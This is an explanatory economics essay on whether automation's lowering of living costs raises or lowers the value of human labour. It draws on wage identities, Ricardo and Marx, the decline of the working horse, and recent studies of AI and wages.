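# Does a Falling Cost of Living from Automation Make Human Labour More or Less Valuable?

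## What it means for labour to gain or lose value when prices fall

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people would otherwise be paid to do. It lowers the cost of making things, which tends to lower their prices. Machines also compete with the people who used to make those things, which can lower those people's wages. Whether human labour becomes more or less valuable depends on how these two effects compare and on what "valuable" means.

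A worker's hour can seem to both gain and lose value in the same year. It seems to be worth more if an hour's pay buys more groceries than it did last year, but less if a machine will do for one dollar what the worker did for thirty.

Some argue that people whose living costs fall can accept lower pay and so stay employable. Others expect cheaper goods to let workers buy more, even if their pay does not rise. Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AI able to do all work could push pay below what a person needs to live on. In Athey and Scott Morton's model in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), market power among AI suppliers can leave displaced workers with lower real wages. Still others argue that the gain goes to whoever owns the machines and the land.

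### Wages and what they buy

The money wage is hourly pay in currency. In October 2026 it averaged $38.00 for American private-sector employees outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026).

The household basket is the goods and services, including housing, that a household buys in a month, and its price is the cost of living. The real wage is the money wage divided by the price of the basket, and it measures how much an hour of work buys. When changes are small, the percentage change in the real wage is roughly the percentage change in the money wage minus the percentage change in prices. In the year to September 2026, average hourly pay rose 3.2% and consumer prices rose 3.7%, so real pay fell by about 0.5%.

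That fall is poor evidence about automation. ABC7 New York's *Jobs report shows US unexpectedly lost jobs in July* (2026) attributes the year's surge in inflation to the Iran war, which drove up the price of fuel and the cost of moving other goods. The pay figure is also a mean over all jobs, so it can change when the mix of jobs changes, even if nobody's pay does.

The reservation wage is the lowest wage at which a person will accept a job. In the New York Fed's *SCE Labor Market Survey*, the average reservation wage in March 2026 was $84,762 a year, the highest in the series. For a full-time year of 2,080 hours, that is nearly $41 an hour, more than the average job pays. The survey includes people who already have jobs and would need a reason to change them. An unemployed person's reservation wage depends more on what they have to live on while out of work.

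The subsistence wage is just enough to cover the necessities of life for someone with no other income. It can be higher or lower than the reservation wage, which is the lowest wage a person will accept. A student with family support may take a job that pays less than the subsistence wage, while an engineer between jobs may turn down one that pays several times more than it.

Employers value an hour of labour by the extra output it produces, called the marginal product of labour. In a competitive market, the value of that output sets the wage. Suppose an extra hour in a bakery yields ten loaves, each worth $3 after ingredients. The baker gains by hiring at $29 and loses by hiring at $31, and competition with other bakers pushes the wage towards $30. If automated bakeries elsewhere lower the value of a loaf to $1.50, the worker still makes ten loaves an hour, but that output now supports a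 wage of only $15.

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. This applies to machines too. Suppose an hour of compute, the computing capacity needed to run AI systems, could earn $40 designing drugs. Using that hour for bookkeeping then costs $40 in lost earnings, however little electricity it takes, so a person who does the same work for $15 is cheaper.

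Lastly, the labour share is the fraction of national income paid for work. The latest American figure, for the second quarter of 2026, is 52.8%, a record low (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The series goes back to 1947, and the share was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

### Four meanings of "valuable"

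Saying that labour is valuable may mean that employers pay a lot for an hour of it, that an hour's pay buys a lot, that workers receive a large share of income, or that many people can find work at a wage they accept. People who disagree about automation are often talking about different measures of value, which can move in opposite directions.

Take the real wage and the labour share. An identity links them, which Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, write as

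w = λ × (Y/L)

where w is the real wage, λ the labour share, Y output and L hours worked. If output per hour is 100 and the share is 60%, the wage is 60. Let automation cut the share to 50% while raising output per hour to 130, and the wage is 65. Workers have a smaller slice of a cake that has grown by more than enough to make up for it.

A falling labour share cannot raise wages without limit, since a share of zero means a wage of zero. Autor and Kausik show that, under their assumptions, wages are highest at some intermediate share, which depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they examine. In the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share is associated with a rise of about 2.4% in the average wage, and that the falling share accounts for about 16% of real wage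 growth between 1954 and 2019. The American estimate is the most reliable because it uses 66 years of data, compared with 26 for the other countries. These results assume competitive markets. If firms gain a larger share through market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, which measures how readily employers swap one for the other when their relative cost changes. Above an elasticity of 1, more AI lowers labour's share of income. Wages fall only above a second, higher threshold, which lies outside the range of existing estimates. Between the two thresholds, wages rise while labour's share falls. Output per worker rises in every case, so higher productivity does not prove that wages have risen.

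Employment can also diverge from the other measures, and it is hard to measure. Gould's *A weakening labor market* reports that American payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026 while unemployment edged down to 4.0%. The unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work, so it can fall while jobs disappear. Neither number shows how many people would work if the pay were acceptable to them.

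### A basket of goods and a plot of land

Suppose automation halves a worker's money wage and cuts the price of the household basket by two thirds, while a plot of land keeps its price.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Money wage, per hour | $30 | $15 |
| Household basket, per month | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Hours of work to buy the basket | 100 | 67 |
| Plot of land | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Hours of work to buy the land | 5,000 | 10,000 |

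The worker's hour now buys 50% more baskets but only half as much land. Both are possible because an hour of labour gains value against a good when that good's price falls by a larger percentage than the wage, and loses value against it otherwise.

Which measure matters more depends on what the worker wants to buy. A tenant who doesn't plan to own anything is better off. Someone saving for the land is worse off, but the wait doesn't double along with the hours of work needed to pay for it, because the cheaper basket lets the worker save a larger share of their pay. At 160 hours a month, this worker used to earn $4,800 and save $1,800, enough to buy the plot in about seven years. Now they earn $2,400 and save $1,400, so it takes about nine.

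The example also assumes that housing gets cheaper along with everything else. If $1,200 of the original $3,000 was rent, and rent stays the same while the other $1,800 of spending falls by two thirds to $600, the basket now costs $1,800, or 120 hours of work at the new wage. The worker has then lost by both measures, even though most of what the household buys costs a third of what it did.

The figures so far do not determine the labour share. If it was 60% at the start, an hour of work paid at $30 produced $50 of output. If each hour now produces twice as many goods, that output sells for about $33 at the new prices, and a $15 wage is 45% of it. In this economy, the employer pays half as much for an hour of work, an hour's wage buys 50% more baskets, and labour's share has fallen by a quarter.

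### Why cheaper living and higher productivity move wages differently

Cheaper living and higher productivity can each put more people in work, but they have opposite effects on the money wage. Suppose, for example, that the first worker hired in a town is worth $50 an hour to employers, and each further worker is worth 20 cents less than the one before. The person most willing to work would accept $10 an hour, and each further person wants 20 cents more than the one before. Employers hire until the last worker is worth just what that worker will accept, which happens at 100 workers and a wage of $30 an hour.

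Now suppose the cost of living falls, lowering everyone's reservation wage by $6. More people will work at any given wage, and they compete for jobs until the market settles at 115 workers and a wage of $27. If reservation wages stay the same and each worker's marginal product rises by $6 instead, employers compete for workers, and the market settles at 115 workers and a wage of $33. Employment is the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by counting jobs.

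In general, if A is what the first worker is worth, R the lowest reservation wage, b the drop in worth with each extra worker and c the rise in reservation wage, then

employment = (A − R) / (b + c)

money wage = (cA + bR) / (b + c)

A lower R raises employment and lowers the wage, while a higher A raises both. When R falls, the size of b determines how much of the effect is lower pay rather than extra jobs. The wage hardly moves if b is small, because employers can use many more workers at nearly the same value. If b is large, extra workers quickly become less useful, so the main effect is lower pay.

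A worker whose wage falls from $30 to $27 is not necessarily worse off. If the basket has become more than a tenth cheaper, $27 buys more than $30 did. But automation may also lower A, by taking over part of what made workers useful. If A and R both fall by $6, employment returns to 100 and the wage drops to $24, so the lower cost of living has only kept the same number of people in work at lower pay.

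The calculation assumes that the wage can move freely. If a legal minimum holds it at $30, the fall in reservation wages raises the number of people looking for work to 130. Employers still want only 100, so 30 people who want work at that wage can't find it.

When workers become more productive, the price of what they make may fall, as when a bakery produces more loaves and bread gets cheaper. The money value of a worker's marginal product rises only if the extra output outweighs any fall in price. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*, workers who become more productive typically earn more, but a firm may cut staff if demand for its product grows little.

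### Why prices in general need not fall

A household basket that drops from $3,000 to $1,000 is a simplified example, because prices in modern economies seldom fall that way. The price level is the average price, in currency, of what consumers buy. A relative price is the price of one thing measured against another, such as the number of loaves that cost as much as a haircut. Automation changes relative prices directly, but the price level depends largely on the central bank. The Federal Reserve, like many other central banks, aims for prices to rise by about 2% a year.

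When production gets cheaper and inflation drops below that target, the bank can lower interest rates. People and firms then spend more, employers compete for workers, and money wages rise until inflation is back at 2%. The gain from automation arrives as wages rising faster than prices. Put in growth rates, Autor and Kausik's identity becomes

money wage growth ≈ inflation + growth of output per hour + growth of the labour share

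With a steady labour share, 3% productivity growth and 2% inflation, money wages grow by 5%. In an economy where money wages stood still, the same productivity growth would show up as prices falling by 3%. The real wage rises by 3% in both. (Borrowers would notice the difference, since a mortgage fixed in dollars gets harder to repay when wages stand still than when they grow.)

Individual prices can fall even when the average price rises. Suppose households spend half their money on factory goods, where output per hour grows by 6% a year, and half on haircuts, where it does not grow. Average productivity growth is 3%, so if average prices rise by 2%, wages rise by 5% in both trades. Haircuts then go up by 5% and factory goods get 1% cheaper. An hour of work buys 6% more factory goods and the same number of haircuts as before. Musalem (2026) writes in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity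 Growth Change the Reality* that when one sector's output becomes relatively cheap, labour and capital often shift to complementary sectors where productivity is lower, which limits the gain for the whole economy. If the goods are substitutes, resources move towards the productive sector instead.

Wages can take time to adjust. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) simulates ten years in which productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than usual, in an economy where wages and prices are slow to change. Inflation stays below its normal rate for the decade because wages lag behind productivity, which lowers firms' costs. The central bank cuts interest rates by about 0.75 percentage points if the surge is a surprise. If everyone expects it, households try to spend their future income early, and the bank has to raise rates by about half a point to keep inflation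 down. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* finds that expecting a boom can push prices up before any of the extra output exists.

The price level alone is a poor guide to whether labour is gaining or losing value, as American figures for 2026 show. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, while consumer prices rose 3.7% and hourly pay 3.2%. Under the identity, these figures imply that the labour share fell by about 2.6% of its previous level, or well over one percentage point. This estimate is rough because hourly pay excludes benefits and consumer prices differ from the prices firms receive, but it is consistent with the record low in the official labour share series.

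## The case that cheaper living keeps people employable

Nobody can work for long at a wage too low to live on unless they have other income. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argued that AI will not replace workers the way engines replaced horses. One reader of the essay objected that people have "a biologically-imposed minimum wage of (say) 100 watts", roughly the power a human body uses. An AI system that did the same work on 10 watts could undercut any human worker.

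People who expect cheap living to protect jobs reply that this "human minimum wage" is not fixed. Firms automate because machines cost less, they point out in online discussions of the question, so the products get cheaper too and people need less money to live. Some look much further ahead, to machines that assemble food, to smaller human bodies that need less of it, or to "uploads", human minds copied into computers, which might cost very little to run. Without the speculation, the argument has three premises:

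1. Automation cuts the price of necessities.
2. People whose necessities cost less can accept lower pay.
3. People who accept lower pay can compete with machines in more tasks.

If all of these hold, the technology that threatens a person's job also lowers the pay at which they can keep it.

### Who keeps the saving

The idea that cheaper necessities make labour cheaper is much older than AI. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo distinguished the market price of labour, which employers pay, from its natural price, which just allows workers to support themselves and raise enough children to replace them. When food and other necessities get cheaper, the natural price falls, and the market price tends to follow because the population grows. Workers who earn more than the natural price raise larger families, the children grow up and compete for jobs, and pay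 drops back.

Ricardo gave the example of a labourer who earns £24 a year and spends half of it on three quarters of wheat (a quarter is eight bushels) at £4 each. If wheat rises to £4 10s. a quarter, the labourer needs £25 10s. a year to live exactly as before. By the same arithmetic, if wheat fell to £2, £18 would be enough, so halving the price of the labourer's main food would let pay fall by 25%.

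Ricardo argued that if trade or machinery makes workers' food and clothing cheaper, wages fall and employers' profits rise. Britain tested this idea in 1846 when it repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain. Ricardo thought cheaper wine, velvet and silk would leave wages unchanged, because workers don't buy them.

Ricardo thought that where machinery adds to a country's capital and makes necessities cheaper, employers compete for workers, money wages rise and living standards improve greatly until the population catches up. In a growing economy, that could take indefinitely long.

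Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, made the same link between cheap goods and cheap workers. In his example, a worker adds six shillings of value to the product in a twelve-hour day. The worker's daily necessities cost five shillings, which take ten hours to earn, and the other two hours produce a surplus of one shilling for the employer. If better methods cut the cost of those necessities to three shillings and pay falls to match, the worker covers them in six hours and the surplus triples to three shillings. The worker still works as long and eats as well as before. Marx wrote that capital therefore constantly tends to cheapen commodities and "by such cheapening to cheapen the labourer himself".

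Employers can lower the cost of labour without intending to. A shirt manufacturer who doubles output per worker wants to undersell rivals, and the rivals copy the method to survive. Shirts get cheaper, and since workers wear shirts, the cost of a worker falls a little for every employer. Marx agreed with Ricardo that cheaper luxuries do not have this effect.

Both arguments are an extreme case of the labour market in the previous section, where a $6 fall in reservation wages took only $3 off the money wage. In the formula, c is the rise in the reservation wage with each extra worker. It is zero if an unlimited number of people will work at the same wage, as in Ricardo's long run. The money wage then equals the reservation wage R, so a $6 fall in living costs takes the full $6 off pay. Employment rises by more than it did in the previous section. Cheaper living can therefore create jobs, as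 its advocates hope, while employers keep the whole saving.

Families in rich countries have become smaller as pay has risen, so Ricardo's population mechanism no longer works there. It may apply better to machines. Another of Tabarrok's readers estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. If firms add AI workers whenever a task pays more than it costs to run one, pay for that task falls to the cost of running the machine. A person's living costs then determine only whether they can afford to do the task for that pay.

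### A race between two costs

Take a worker whose household basket costs $3,000 a month, of which $1,200 is housing. At 160 hours of work a month, the lowest wage that pays for the basket is

floor = (housing + everything else) / hours = ($1,200 + $1,800) / 160 = $18.75 an hour

The worker can still undercut a machine that does the same work for $20 an hour, but then the machine's cost falls to $2 an hour.

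| | At the start | Everything but housing falls by 90% | Housing falls by 90% too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, per month | $1,200 | $1,200 | $120 |
| Everything else, per month | $1,800 | $180 | $180 |
| Worker's floor, per hour | $18.75 | $8.63 | $1.88 |
| Machine, per hour | $20 | $2 | $2 |
| Cheaper option | Worker | Machine | Worker |

If rent stays at $1,200 a month while most goods become 90% cheaper, the worker still needs an hourly wage more than four times the machine's hourly cost. Rent alone requires $7.50 an hour, so the worker could not match the machine even if food, clothing and transport were free. Longer hours would not realistically close the gap, because at $2 an hour the worker would need to work 690 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month to pay for a month's basket. Rent would have to fall to $140 before the worker could match the machine on a normal schedule.

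Even a worker who keeps the job gains nothing from the cheaper goods, because the machine's price caps the wage. At the start, the worker could earn at most $20 an hour, or $3,200 a month, which buys 1.07 baskets. By the end, everything costs a tenth as much, but the worker can earn at most $2 an hour, or $320 a month, which still buys 1.07 baskets.

A household might have very little time to adjust. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five standard tests of AI performance, or benchmarks, in mathematics, science and games. They estimated that this cost fell by 47% a quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest when a capability is new, and two years later it falls about 4.7-fold a year.

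At the average rate of decline, the cost of a machine would fall from $20 an hour to $2 in about 11 months. At the slower rate, it would take about 18. A tenant who signed a one-year lease at the start of the faster fall would still be paying the old rent when the machine reached $2 an hour.

The cost of an hour's real work probably falls more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and one of their readers pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result. A robot that lays bricks also needs motors and steel, whose prices do not follow the price of computing. Slower progress would give housing more time to get cheaper. But however long the machine takes to reach $2, the basket has to become 89% cheaper for this worker to match it.

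### Willing to work for less, but still not hired

Even if housing does get cheap, people may still refuse lower pay, because the reservation wage depends on more than prices. The economist Ben Golub, in a post quoted under Tabarrok's essay, objected that the 100 watts are a cost, not a minimum wage. Unlike a legal minimum, a living cost rules out low pay only for people with nothing else to live on. With $1,060 a month from savings, a partner or the state, the worker whose rent stayed at $1,200 could live on a $2 wage, but the money would also make it easier to turn the job down.

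What people consider necessary changes as well. Ricardo's natural price of labour included whatever habit had made essential. He remarked that an English labourer would think a wage too low if it bought only potatoes and a mud cabin, though workers elsewhere managed on that. He also noted that ordinary comforts in the English cottages of his day would once have counted as luxuries. If people's idea of a decent life rises with the wealth around them, their reservation wages can stay high while prices fall. There is no reason to expect reservation wages to fall as fast as prices, though studies of job seekers can show how closely the two move together.

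Accepting lower pay may also fail to win a worker the job, because employers pay for more than wages. They pay payroll taxes and cover recruitment, training, supervision and a place to work. If these come to $3 an hour, a machine that costs $2 an hour is cheaper than a person who works for nothing.

When a person works with an AI system, their pay is limited by what they add. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) points out that a pair that produces only slightly more than the AI alone does not justify a human wage. If the AI produces $10 of work an hour and the pair produces $12, an employer will pay the person at most $2 an hour, regardless of the cost of living. People can add much more where mistakes do serious harm, as in surgery or aviation, because preventing one error may be worth more than a day of cheap output.

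Equipment matters too. Most people need tools, vehicles or machinery to be productive, and investors can put the same money into automation that needs no people. The discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history* includes a small model of this choice. With L hours of human work and K units of equipment, people produce

output = A_h × L^α × K^(1−α)

where A_h is how good the technology for human workers is, and α is usually taken as about two thirds. In a fully automated operation, each unit of capital produces A_r. Investors move money between the two until the last unit earns the same in each, so better robots draw equipment away from people. Workers with less equipment produce less, and the wage ends up proportional to

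A_h × (A_h / A_r)^((1−α)/α)

For the wage not to fall, the technology for human workers (A_h) has to improve at least a third as fast as full automation (A_r). If A_r grows by 10% a year and A_h by 2%, the wage falls by about 2% a year. This is a fall in the real wage, because the model has only one good and measures pay in it. Robots make that good more plentiful every year, but an hour of human work buys less of it. The result depends on the two growth rates, which the model takes as given, so it shows that such a fall is possible but not that it is likely.

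Living more cheaply may also be a harm in itself. Nobody suffers if the same flat and food cost less, but competition for jobs may push people to lower their costs by giving things up. Someone who moves into a dormitory can accept lower pay than their neighbours and get the job. Once the neighbours move into dormitories too, they have all given up their homes and none of them has an advantage. Some people who imagine radically cheaper ways to live worry about this pressure to adopt them.

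Ricardo also warned that workers who already live on the cheapest food have nothing to fall back on when the harvest fails, because "they are already so low, that they can fall no lower". He wanted workers to acquire a taste for comforts, even though such a taste raises the natural price of labour.

### Cheaper feed did not save the working horse

Working horses are a hard case for the argument because their numbers fell even though their food got cheaper. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Yet American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001).

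Tractors probably helped to make feed cheaper. A mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for feed, and at the peak in 1915 American farmers used 93 million acres to feed horses and mules. Every team that a tractor replaced left more feed for the remaining animals, which made them cheaper to keep. This process, which advocates of the cheap-living argument also expect for people, may have slowed the switch to tractors. The share of American farms with horses or mules and no tractor was still 53% in 1940, and fell to 17% by 1954.

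Feed was only part of the cost of a horse. In *Cost of Work Horses on California Farms*, Adams (1926) found that 812 work horses on 187 farms cost an average of $172 each per year at 1922 prices. Feed made up $96 of that, or 56%. Much of the rest was barn space, depreciation, and labour for feeding, grooming and cleaning. At those prices, halving the cost of feed would have made a horse 28% cheaper to keep. Free feed would have made it 56% cheaper, still far short of the 89% that the worker in the example needs.

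Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that urban land for stables and the human time needed to care for horses became scarce. The figures support the point about care more strongly than the point about land. On the farms in Adams's survey, chores made up 14% to 21% of the cost of a horse, and shelter only 7% to 8%. Olmstead and Rhode cite government estimates that by 1944 tractors saved farmers 760 million hours a year of looking after animals, compared with 940 million hours in the fields.

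Land may have mattered more in cities. The number of non-farm horses fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, well before the steepest decline on farms. Land could explain the earlier decline, but so could trucks becoming practical on city streets before tractors became practical in fields.

Adams also calculated that an hour of a horse's work cost 7.7 cents if the horse worked 2,250 hours a year and 22.9 cents if it worked 750. Shelter, equipment and depreciation cost the same when the horse stood idle, and feed cost only a little less. A tractor that took over only the ploughing therefore made each hour of the horse's other work more expensive.

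People who lose part of their work to a machine also need a higher hourly wage to cover the same living costs. If a worker who spends $3,000 a month on necessities can find only 80 hours of work a month instead of 160, the lowest wage they can live on doubles from $18.75 to $37.50 an hour. Partial automation can therefore raise the hourly wage a person needs before it makes anything they buy cheaper.

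The comparison with horses has limits. Tractors made feed cheaper but did little to reduce the cost of a stable or a vet, whereas AI and robots could in principle build homes and provide care as well. The discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history* concedes that this weakens the analogy. Horse numbers also partly recovered. Olmstead and Rhode report that the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, with more on farms than in 1960. Almost all of them were kept for recreation rather than work.

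### Why people may fare better than horses

In his answer to the horse comparison, Tabarrok expects people to stay employed because they will become more productive and others will want what they make. This answer does not depend on cheap living. In the labour market described earlier, he expects a higher A, the value of a worker to employers, whereas the cheap-living argument relies on a lower R.

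Tabarrok's case starts from how closely a machine substitutes for the worker. Two kinds of labour are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. Tabarrok thinks engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by about the same factor at ploughing and at pulling carts. One AI system, however, might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. An economist who freed half of that system for programming would add the work of 500 engineers, which is an example of comparative advantage. Tabarrok adds that employers do not treat workers with and without degrees as perfect substitutes, so it would be odd if people and AI were.

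He acknowledges that greater output does not guarantee higher pay, because prices may fall by more than output rises. But unlike horses, people can use new technology. Farmers can drive tractors, and they still earn a living even though food has become far cheaper, because each of them now grows much more of it.

People also own the machines and decide how to spend the income from them. When engines made the economy richer, people spent little of the extra income on anything a horse could provide. Tabarrok expects people to spend much of the income from AI on services that are hard to automate, and on handmade goods that they value because a person made them.

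Several of his readers were not persuaded. One pointed out that horses were never perfect substitutes for engines, since they steer themselves, find their own fuel, heal and reproduce. Most were replaced anyway, because buyers chose whichever did the job more cheaply, and manufacturers could always build more engines. If firms can likewise add AI systems at will, a person's relative strengths are worth much less than if the number of AI systems were fixed.

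Tabarrok names conditions under which he would be wrong. One is rapid progress in robotics while AI's intelligence stalls, which would bring machines closer to perfect substitutes for people without making the economy much richer. Another is a world in which people spend most of their time and money in virtual reality, on status goods that only AI can produce.

Any estimate of how much spending on human work might survive is guesswork, but Economic Forces gives a lower bound for one scenario. Suppose human labour disappears from 85% of the economy, and the other 15% of spending goes to services such as elder care, surgery and live performance, where at least 30% of the price pays for human work. Labour's share of income is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. Since the share is now about half, the economy would have to grow about elevenfold for workers' total pay to buy as much as it does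 today.

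## The case that cheaper goods raise real wages

Some people expect automation to raise real wages, so that an hour of work buys more whatever happens to the hourly wage in dollars. When automation lowers prices, customers can buy what they bought before and have money left. When they spend it, other businesses need more workers. By contrast, people who rely on a lower cost of living to protect jobs expect workers to get by on less money.

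Manning, in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, thinks earlier forecasts of mass unemployment were wrong because they counted only the workers machines would displace. The workers who gain are harder to see because they are scattered across existing occupations, while the losers are concentrated.

Economists call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect. The productivity effect is the extra demand for workers that comes from cheaper production. Wages rise if the productivity effect is larger. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) gives conditions under which it must be larger.

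### Wages as a remainder

Take an economy that makes a single good, which people can either consume or use as equipment. Wages are whatever remains of output after the owners of the equipment, or capital, have taken their return:

wages = output − gross return × capital

The gross return is the interest rate plus depreciation, the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If output is 100, capital is 300, and the gross return is 10%, owners receive 30 and workers receive 70.

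Suppose better technology lifts output to 120 with the same workers and equipment. If the gross return stays at 10%, owners still receive 30 and wages rise to 90. Workers get the whole gain, even if the new technology does work that people used to do.

Investors may respond by adding equipment, but this cannot lower wages if the return on capital stays constant, because investors buy a machine only if it adds at least as much to output each year as it costs to use, which is 10% of its price. If they add another 300 of capital and output rises by 36, to 156, owners receive 60 and workers 96. Wages are then 37% higher than at the start, although the labour share has fallen from 70% to 62%.

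The general proof takes one line of calculus. Let L be hours of work, w the wage, K capital, R the gross return, θ the level of technology and F the output these produce. Then

L × dw/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂K − R) × dK/dθ

Firms invest until one more unit of capital produces exactly R, which makes the bracket zero. That leaves ∂F/∂θ, the extra output from better technology, which is positive.

The proof depends on R staying constant. If the gross return in the example rises to 20% when the technology improves, owners take 60 of the 120 and wages fall to 60. Workers lose whenever the return rises above about 16.7%.

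A rise in the return on capital may be temporary. Just after a new technology arrives, the economy still has its old capital stock of 300, and each machine may earn 20% because machines have become more useful. High returns attract investment until the return falls back to 10%, by which time wages are above 90. Manning accepts that technology can lower wages while capital is fixed, but argues that capital does not stay fixed. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting, so they do not estimate how long workers would have to wait for that adjustment.

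The economist Herbert Simon had reached much the same result in a book of 1965, as Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) recounts. Simon treated a technology as a recipe in which a unit of output takes a hours of labour and b units of capital. With an interest rate r, competition drives the cost of that unit down to its price, which is set at 1:

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

If the recipe takes half an hour of labour and half a unit of capital, and interest is 10%, the wage is 0.90. Suppose an automated recipe takes 0.3 hours and 0.6 units of capital. At the old wage it costs only 0.93, so firms adopt it and expand, and competition for workers raises the wage to 1.13. But if demand for equipment raises the interest rate to 30%, the wage falls to 0.73. Simon thought technology could lower real wages only by making capital scarce enough to raise interest rates sharply.

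### Many goods and many kinds of worker

Caselli and Manning extend the argument to any number of goods and kinds of labour. They assume perfect competition, a constant interest rate and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. They also assume that people will work for any wage above zero, so their argument does not involve the reservation wage, which is central to the cheap-living argument.

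They also assume that all consumers divide their spending in the same way, so that one price index fits everyone. A tenant who spends half their income on rent may gain much less from cheap goods than that index suggests.

They prove three results:

- Better technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods, such as machinery, do not become dearer relative to consumer goods.
- Whatever happens to those prices, at least one kind of worker gains.
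- If people can move freely between occupations, every kind of worker gains, because pay differences between occupations then stay the same and all wages rise together.

In the version they published in 2019, Caselli and Manning describe a fall in everyone's wages as "unlikely" rather than impossible.

The condition on prices matters because people who already own machines gain when machines become more expensive. Suppose an economy makes 100 units of consumer goods a year and has 300 machines, each worth one unit. Interest and depreciation are each 5% a year, so 15 machines wear out every year and the owners pay to replace them. The owners consume the 15 units they earn in interest. Workers get the other 85, with 75 going to those who make consumer goods and 10 to those who make machines.

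A new technology then raises the output of consumer goods to 110 and doubles what an extra machine adds to it. Nobody has found a better way to build machines, so their price doubles. Owners now consume 30 units, which leaves 80 for workers. Pay for the workers who build machines doubles to 20, while pay for those who make consumer goods drops from 75 to 60. The average wage has fallen even though output has risen. If workers could switch to building machines, the extra supply would bring the price of machines back down.

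American data have supported the condition for years. Investment goods were 12% cheaper relative to consumer goods at the end of 2024 than in 2017, according to DiCecio's *Relative Price of Investment Goods*. Equipment alone became 31% cheaper by the same measure, according to ALFRED's *Relative Price of Equipment*.

Newer figures support this case less strongly. The quarterly rates in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment (chain-type price index)* imply that investment prices rose about 3.3% in the year to mid-2026. Consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September, so the gap between the two rates seems to have become small.

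Even when the average wage rises, many workers may lose. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into those whom AI can replace and those who complement it. As long as firms use both AI and replaceable workers for the same purpose, a replaceable worker earns what the equivalent AI output costs. Both kinds of worker help to build AI. In the simplest version of the model, if each kind accounts for half the cost of building AI, doubling the productivity of that work quadruples the pay of complementary workers relative to replaceable ones. This pay ratio does not depend on how many workers of each kind there are.

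How easily people change occupation therefore matters. Manning finds that American occupations whose employment grew 10% more than others between 1980 and 2012 had wage growth only about 0.5% higher, or no higher when he gives large occupations more weight. This suggests that workers, especially new ones, move into growing occupations before large pay gaps open up. He calls the evidence suggestive rather than definitive, and because it covers three decades, it doesn't show how quickly somebody who loses a job can move to a new occupation.

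Studies of particular places show losses more clearly than gains. The research described in WITA's *Robots and jobs* found that employment and wages fell between 1990 and 2007 in the American areas most exposed to industrial robots. But because it compared those areas with others, it would miss most of the gain to buyers if robots made cars cheaper throughout the country.

Attempts to measure the gain directly have had mixed results. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a literature review, lists six studies with ambiguous or indirect evidence on whether technology raises real incomes. One found that robots lowered both wages and prices, which could leave workers better or worse off.

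### Bottlenecks

When machines take over a task, workers may be better off if the machines do it extremely cheaply. Jones (2026) argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, an essay for AI Frontiers, that most spending goes to what the economy does badly. When machines make one step of production nearly free, spending shifts to the steps that still need people, which he calls bottlenecks.

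His main historical example is farming, which employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% now. By 2001 a combine harvester could process a million pounds of corn in eight hours. Yet real income per worker is about 25 times what it was in the late 18th century, and makers of farm machinery receive only a tiny part of national income.

Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for storage, transport, processing and retail, which still need many people.

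Computing has followed a similar course. Jones estimates that in the minute a person needs to do one multiplication, his smartphone can do about 500 billion, at about a five-thousandth of the cost of that person's time. Computers are now everywhere, but business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at only around 4% of GDP. Households spend several times more on restaurant meals than on computers, because cooks and waiters have become only modestly more productive.

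In this pattern, known as Baumol's cost disease, services whose productivity hardly grows become relatively expensive and take up a growing part of spending. Despite the name, this benefits the people who provide those services, because they receive the high prices as pay.

In one example, a product takes $40 of human work. A machine then takes over half of that work for just under $20, leaving $20 of human work. Later the cost of the machine's work falls to $2. The table assumes that hourly pay stays at $20 and total spending on the product stays at $40,000.

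| | All human work | Machine barely cheaper | Machine far cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work per product | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| Machine work per product | $0 | $20 | $2 |
| Price | $40 | $40 | $22 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 100% | 50% | 91% |
| Products sold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,818 |
| Hours of human work | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,818 |
| Products that workers' total pay can buy | 1,000 | 500 | 1,653 |

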